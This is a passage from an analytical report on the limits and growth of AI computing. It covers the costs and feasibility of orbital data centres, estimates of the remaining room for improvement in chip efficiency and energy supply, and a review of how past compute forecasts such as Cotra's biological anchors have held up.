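The second way is to add up the rocket's costs. Google's team estimates that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX $460 per kilogram if it flew each rocket once, $60 if it reused the parts ten times and $15 if it reused them a hundred times. With tenfold reuse and a 75% profit margin, customers would pay under $250 per kilogram. This estimate supports the $200 projection better, but it depends on reuse targets that SpaceX has yet to meet.

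### When orbit would be cheaper

At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-like satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year over a five-year life. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for power, so Google's team concludes that launch could cost about as much as electricity does now. The team notes that this is not a full economic comparison. It leaves out the cost of making the satellite and the cost of the buildings that an orbital data centre would not need.

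Data centres in orbit and on the ground need the same chips, so the satellite and its launch have to cost less than the buildings, power equipment and electricity they replace. Those cost about $2,400 per kilowatt per year, based on Epoch AI's figures. If the satellite's cost is spread over the same lifetime as the servers, at the same cost of capital, $2,400 a year pays for about $10,000 per kilowatt up front. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt could therefore cost at most $250 per kilogram, including launch, and one weighing 20 kg per kilowatt could cost at most $500.

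Launch at $200 per kilogram leaves $50 to $300 per kilogram to build everything except the chips. The solar panels, radiators, thrusters and laser links would have to cost less per kilogram than a laptop and, in the heavier case, only about twice as much per kilogram as a car.

Turyshev allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together, assuming 40 kg per kilowatt and a higher range of costs on the ground. That budget would also have to cover communications, operations and failures. Van Berkel is more optimistic about launch, at $2 billion per gigawatt, but this assumes $200 per kilogram and Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt. With Turyshev's masses and the same price per kilogram, launch would cost $7 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt.

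Moving computing into orbit would save only about 28% of the $8.5 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's site costs each year, even if the satellites and launches were free, because chips make up most of the rest. Technicians replace failed chips by hand on the ground, but repairs are impractical in orbit, so Google's team expects to carry spares, which add mass and cost.

The wait for power on Earth is a stronger argument for satellites. An operator that has bought $30,000 of hardware per kilowatt and waits a year for a grid connection loses about $7,200 per kilowatt in capital costs. That is most of the $10,000 budget for a satellite. If satellites saved a year of waiting, they could cost far more and still be worthwhile. But an operator could also build its own power station, so this saving applies only where building one is also slow.

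In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) base their case for space data centres on limits to both ground sites and chip production. They expect costs in space to match those on Earth in the late 2030s, but think orbital data centres could become viable sooner. Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Given the figures above, that is very unlikely with launch at $1,500 or more per kilogram.

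### Can satellites train a model?

In a July 2026 paper, Van Berkel considers it feasible to run a trained model in orbit, because the model could fit on a single satellite that needs little contact with the others. Training a frontier model there is much harder, since thousands of satellites would have to share their results after every batch.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of about the same power. On the ground, layers of switches give each rack many paths to every other, and 28,800 terabytes per second can pass between the two halves of the machine. The satellites would form a cubic grid, each linked by laser to its six nearest neighbours. At Starlink's 100 gigabits per second per link, only 10 terabytes per second could pass between the two halves.

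Suppose each satellite holds a copy of a model with a trillion parameters.

1. After each batch, the satellites exchange 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes. This takes 1.2 seconds.
2. A batch of a million tokens needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At half of peak speed, the machine does 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (in 8- to 16-bit formats), so the arithmetic takes 3 milliseconds.
3. The satellites therefore spend about 400 times as long communicating as computing.

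Van Berkel roughly estimates that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground, and that even ten years is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to make it competitive.

The result depends heavily on the batch size and the speed of the links. A batch of a million tokens is too small for such a large machine, because even on the ground, an update of 3 milliseconds would be shorter than the 3.6-millisecond minimum that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for a 100-layer model. In their base case of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes 12 milliseconds and the amount of data exchanged stays the same.

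Google's 2025 plan includes links of about 10 terabits per second, 100 times faster than Starlink's, which are possible only because the satellites would fly so close together. With those links, the exchange would also take 12 milliseconds, and the gap would nearly disappear. Some gap would remain because common methods of sharing results send data across such a grid several times, and messages that hop between many satellites arrive late. Van Berkel accepts that faster links could be a "game changer" but doubts that anyone can steer tens of thousands of laser beams reliably enough. In a short-distance laboratory test, Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, a twelfth of its target.

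Radiation is another problem for training. Google's team tested its Trillium chip in a proton beam. The memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the dose expected in five years, but the chip had no permanent failures from accumulated radiation at up to 20 times that dose. It also made silent errors, wrong results that no check catches, at a rate equivalent to about nine per chip per year in orbit. With 100,000 chips, one would occur every 36 seconds. The team considers this rate probably acceptable for running models but says its effect on training needs more study.

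### Where the projects stand

On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Six days later NVIDIA presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin platform that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Kyber Galaxy will go into SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites and possibly into other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

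Google has booked a flight for its Suncatcher satellites on New Glenn, a large rocket made by Blue Origin, according to Jewett (2026), *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*. The start-up Starcloud raised another $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett (2026), *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

These plans require launching far more mass than the launch industry can now carry. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) puts the full Starmind constellation at 175 GW. At 20 to 40 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 3.5 to 7 million tonnes. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would need 3,500 to 7,000 Starship flights a year, each carrying 200 tonnes, just to replace them. Google's projected launch cost of $200 per kilogram assumes 180 flights a year.

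Between 0.7 and 1.4 million tonnes of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which burning up only 10,000 tonnes a year produced enough aluminium oxide particles to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C. SpaceX is more cautious than Musk about the schedule. Van Berkel quotes a May 2026 filing with the US financial regulator, in which the company wrote that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

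## What the remaining room means for AI forecasts

Forecasters use hardware limits to estimate how much computing power AI developers could eventually have, and growth rates to estimate when they could have it. Chip limits are only part of the calculation, because developers can also buy more chips and write software that needs fewer operations.

### Forethought's sum

In March 2025, Forethought added up the room for improvement in all three. It measured the total in effective compute, where halving the operations a program needs to get the same result counts the same as doubling the hardware.

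| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| Better chips of the present kind | 2 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 in all |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | 14 in all |

The gains from the three sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Hardware alone gives 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 with the Sun's whole energy output. Including software raises the totals to 23 and 32.

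The 2 orders of magnitude for present-day chips come from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate, and the 6 is rounded down from the 6.5 in Forethought's count of bit erasures. The production figure is also rounded down by half an order of magnitude, so the hardware total for Earth is closer to 12 orders of magnitude than 11.

The estimate for software is the largest and has the weakest basis. Forethought supposes that a future model will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, compares this with 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, and gets 5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. It then adds 4 to 10 more, because people study for only a small part of their lives and evolution did not find the best possible brain. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the figure of 12 is its midpoint.

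### Checking the production estimate

Forethought gets the 5 orders of magnitude for production on Earth by multiplying a 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in the energy people capture.

Forethought estimates that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, since data centres used 1 to 1.5% and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that. A hundredfold rise would take AI's share to 10 to 30%.

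AI chips have already used part of that room. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At 700 W each, 15 million H100s would draw 10.5 GW, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says whole sites draw roughly twice as much as their chips. That makes about 21 GW, or 0.6% of the roughly 3,500 GW that the world's power stations generate on average. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, since newer chips do more per watt than the H100. Growing from 0.6% to between 10 and 30% would be only a 17- to 50-fold increase.

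**Solar power on Earth.** The factor of 3,000 is too high for today's solar panels. People use energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts (TW, 10¹² watts), and 3,000 times that is 57,000 TW. About 90,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, so covering every ocean and continent with panels that convert 20% of it would yield only 18,000 TW.

Covering a tenth of the land, about as much as farmers use for crops, would yield roughly 520 TW. If a fifth of that went to AI, it would be about 100 TW, which is 15,000 times the 7 GW in the middle of Forethought's starting range and 5,000 times the 21 GW of early 2026. The room for production on Earth would then be about 4 orders of magnitude, or about 3 if only 1% of the land were covered.

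**The Sun.** The last step multiplies energy capture by another billion. Combined with the factor of 3,000, that is 5.7 × 10²⁵ W, about 15% of what the Sun emits, so the 14 orders of magnitude do not require more power than the Sun provides. The error in the previous step does not change the total, because if people can capture less on Earth, the jump from there to the Sun's full output is larger by the same factor.

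The sum leaves out the hardware's cost and mass. At the Rubin rack's 127 W/kg, 100 TW of computing would weigh about 800 million tonnes. At $30 per watt, it would cost $3,000 trillion, roughly 26 times the world economy's annual output. If the racks cost $24 per kilogram, as a car does, the total would be $19 trillion. Energy therefore becomes the limit only if hardware gets far cheaper per kilogram.

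The factors are also less independent than adding them implies. Adiabatic chips save energy by running slowly, so reaching the highest efficiency would require building many more chips to use the same power.

### From room to years

If efficiency grows by a fixed percentage each year, the time to reach a limit is

years = ln(room) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

At Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years (ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4). Counting from the H100's release in 2022, ordinary silicon chips would reach their estimated limit in 2038. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 44 years, until 2069.

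| Annual gain | Basis | Years for 200-fold | Years for 6.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | H100 to Rubin in FP16, at the lower power setting | 47 | 132 |
| 28% | improvements within reach by 2030 | 21 | 61 |
| 40% | Epoch AI's trend | 16 | 44 |
| 65% | AMD's target for its racks | 11 | 30 |

Because growth compounds, a large error in the limit changes the date of reaching it only modestly. Ho and colleagues' estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, which growth of 40% a year would cover in less than five years. Slowing growth from 40% to 28% a year would delay the 200-fold gain by about as long, and the Landauer limit by some 16 years.

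The projected date for reaching the limit is also five years later than it was for the H100. In FP4, Rubin's efficiency is still 240 to 310 times below the estimated limit, so growth at the same 40% a year would reach it in 2042 or 2043. Part of the delay comes from the change of number format, and part from efficiency having grown by less than 40% a year.

All these dates assume steady growth up to the limit. Gains usually get harder as a technology approaches its limit, so the last tenfold gain would probably take longer than the one before it.

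### If AI speeds up chip research

Forethought expects a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. Suppose efficiency grows at 40% a year until 2030, and AI then multiplies the pace of research. "Twice the pace" means that a gain that used to take two years takes one. Starting from Rubin, chips would reach the limits as follows.

| Pace of research from 2030 | Limit for ordinary silicon (FP4) | Forethought's Landauer limit (FP8) |
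|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2043 | 2071 |
| twice as fast | 2036 | 2051 |
| three times as fast | 2034 | 2044 |
| ten times as fast | 2031 | 2034 |

In the last row, chips improve by a factor of 70 in about 15 months, which is hard to believe however capable AI becomes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, just building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years. A new manufacturing process also needs new machines and many rounds of test wafers, and each round takes months in the factory.

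*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* doubts that current AI will transform chip design, though the essay's author admits to being uncertain. Deciding where to place circuits and how to route the wires between them is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that finds the best layout quickly in every case. The essay mentions a Google system that shortened the wires on one of the company's chips by 6.2%, which is a useful gain but one a designer gets only once.

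The NP-hardness of chip layout is a weak argument that AI will gain little from better layouts, because it applies equally to human designers, who have never needed perfect layouts. Google's system is better evidence, because it shortened wires by only 6.2%, which would save about 3% of a chip's energy if wires use half of it. Better layouts of today's components cannot yield a 200-fold gain. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from lower voltages, smaller switches and shorter paths to memory.

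AI could help with those too, by searching for materials and simulating devices before anyone builds them. Its role in research is growing fast in at least one field, mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Chip research will probably speed up less because new devices, unlike proofs, have to be manufactured before they can be fully tested. Its pace doubling or tripling after 2030 seems possible, but a tenfold acceleration would also require much faster experiments and construction.

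### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast to include a hardware limit is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and used the brain and its evolution to guess how much computing the training would take.

The price of computing was one of the inputs. As Epoch AI summarises it, Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by 6 orders of magnitude. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how Cotra expected the first 144-fold gain to come about over some 20 years:

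| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6× |
| Spreading research costs over longer product lives | 2× |
| Lower sale prices as improvement slows | 2× |
| Economies of scale and further optimisation | 2× |

The factors in the last three rows multiply to 8, and none of them requires better technology. Cotra expected hardware to improve first and then get cheaper once chip designs stopped changing so often.

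So far, performance per dollar has grown at least as fast as Cotra assumed, which was a doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. But this estimate covers only three years, and performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds a doubling time of about 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's.

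Nobody can test the levelling-off yet, but we can compare it with the physical limits. Cotra's reference chip was the V100, which cost about $1 an hour to rent. At its peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP16, a dollar bought 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 6 orders of magnitude more is 4.3 × 10²³. If the hardware cost nothing, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁷ J of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough for chips at Ho and colleagues' limit to perform 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in FP4, or 1.0 × 10²² in FP16.

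Cotra's plateau is therefore 2.5 times what ordinary silicon can deliver at that electricity price in FP4, and about 40 times what it can deliver in FP16. Reaching it would require almost free hardware, plus either cheaper electricity or a different technology.

In quotations collected by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra, who had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts, calls the hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the report's estimates. Cotra also expected new kinds of hardware to break through the plateau eventually.

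The plateau matters only if transformative AI needs an enormous amount of computing. If the hardware ran at a third of its capacity, as Cotra assumed, $1 trillion would buy about 1.4 × 10³⁵ FLOP at the plateau price. Cotra's middle estimates of the computing required ranged from 10²⁸ FLOP, based on one human lifetime, to 10⁴¹, based on the whole of evolution. The plateau would make the highest of these unaffordable without better algorithms but would hardly affect the lowest. A single training run would reach other limits first. In their base case, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that latency limits a three-month run to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

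Most of the error came from a different input, the rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra was close on prices and spending but assumed that algorithms would get about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. When John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, its median for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. At these growth rates, the median date comes long before hardware reaches any plateau.

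Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 (32-bit numbers). Its model used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and explained almost all the progress with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores (processing units).

In the model, transistors shrink at their historical rate until they reach a minimum size of 0.7 to 3 nm, with a median date of 2030. Designers then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each, until about 2033, when that also stops and performance no longer improves.

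NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and Rubin at 130, both without tensor cores. Rubin has therefore just entered the predicted range, and performance by this measure has grown by only 18% a year since 2022. At that rate, chips would reach the top of the range around 2039.

The forecast has held up, but the quantity it describes is no longer a very useful measure for AI, because that quantity leaves out tensor cores, which do nearly all the arithmetic in AI models. With tensor cores, Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16 and 35 × 10¹⁵ in FP4, or 4 and 35 times the top of the range.

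The size limit is also questionable. It is based on the size of an atom, but the model takes transistor size from the name of the manufacturing process. Epoch AI found that these names had tracked the smallest dimension closely in the past, but *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* puts the transistors of a "2 nm" process at about 45 nm.

The forecast's price figure is wrong. Epoch AI gives 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar for GPUs at the plateau, assuming they last three years. A GPU that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 10²² FLOP in three years, so the figure would be right only if the GPU cost one dollar.

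### Where the growth comes from now

Making more chips currently adds more computing power than making better ones. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Growth may have begun to slow further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect the gap between two chip generations, since the data end before NVIDIA recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

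The identity from the first section, FLOP/s = FLOP/J × watts, splits this growth into efficiency and power. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, the total power of the chips sold has to rise by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8, each year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency then accounts for 37% of the growth and power for 63%. However, Epoch AI counts chips by their dense 8-bit speed, and efficiency in FP8 rose by only 28 to 36% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, efficiency would account for only 27 to 34% of the growth.

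The largest machines show the same split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Their power demand doubled each year, while performance per watt rose by 34% a year. Few systems had more than 10,000 chips in 2019, but xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in 2024.

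The 2.5-fold yearly growth in total performance can also be split into performance per dollar and spending. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, spending on chips has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year to make up the rest.

Neither power nor spending can keep growing this fast for long. If AI's power use grew 1.8-fold a year from 21 GW in early 2026, it would reach a fifth of today's electricity generation by about 2032, a decade before efficiency, improving 40% a year, reached its estimated limit. Spending would reach its limits almost as soon. Epoch AI says that AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and that building faster would require dramatic economic changes. If that spending grew 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed the world's present annual economic output in about nine years.

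Training is more constrained, because the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of chips sold. Developers can sustain this growth only while they can give a growing share of their chips to each training run or let runs last longer.

Once spending levels off, computing will grow only as fast as performance per dollar. At the current rate of 49% a year, a tenfold increase would take just under six years, instead of the two and a half it takes now. Hardware efficiency, which supplies the smaller part of the growth today, would then matter much more.

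Peak speed also measures only part of what the hardware can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on memory speed and software, which a count of peak operations leaves out.

### The case that chips will stop improving

Some writers expect progress to end well before chips reach the physical limits. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* gives two reasons to think transistors will stop shrinking by about 2030. First, random thermal motion would start to switch silicon transistors on and off at gate lengths below 4 to 5 nm. Second, the light that prints circuits cannot make features much smaller than its wavelength, and the head of the industry's roadmap expected manufacturers to reach that limit in about 2029. Constantin adds that the cost per transistor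 stopped falling as early as 2011.

Fifteen years later, the cost argument looks weaker. Computing per dollar rose 37-fold between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, although transistors had supposedly stopped getting cheaper. Designers achieved this by adding tensor cores and using numbers with fewer bits, so each transistor did more useful computation. But these gains are hard to repeat because little overhead and few bits are left to remove.

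Constantin also forecast that memory bandwidth would limit AI training, and that forecast has already failed. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. Constantin calculated that if the time a training run spends moving data to and from memory could at most double, the computing in a run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would put GPT-5's arrival in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A model's name is a poor guide to its size, but training compute was growing fivefold a year, so it passed the 2030 bound within months.

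The calculation failed because it extrapolated from ordinary memory and treated bandwidth as fixed for the whole training run. Each GPU has its own memory, so a developer who buys ten times as many GPUs also gets ten times the bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory has also improved much faster than ordinary memory, from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to about 19 on Rubin.

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues more carefully that progress will end in perhaps 30 years. It argues that engineers have already tried most plausible ideas, and that the industry has considered and rejected X-ray printing twice. Many companies have tried to replace silicon transistors, but none has succeeded, despite the enormous potential reward. Taller memory stacks cost more per layer and have longer wires, so stacking probably stops paying off beyond some height.

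Thirty years is compatible with the physical estimates. A 200-fold gain over that time is 19% a year, about half of Epoch AI's trend. The small FP16 gain from the H100 to Rubin supports the essay's argument about diminishing returns. But the failure of earlier alternatives is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of them had to compete with silicon that was improving by a third or more every year. A superconducting or adiabatic chip that takes ten years to develop has a better chance if silicon has stopped improving.

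Computing would keep getting cheaper even if technical progress halted. According to the essay, every country would catch up with the best manufacturers within about ten years, as those manufacturers' secrets spread and their machines became available. Competition would then reduce margins like NVIDIA's. Owners could also keep chips for decades, because no better ones would replace them. Cotra's forecast likewise includes an eightfold gain from lower costs and longer product lives.
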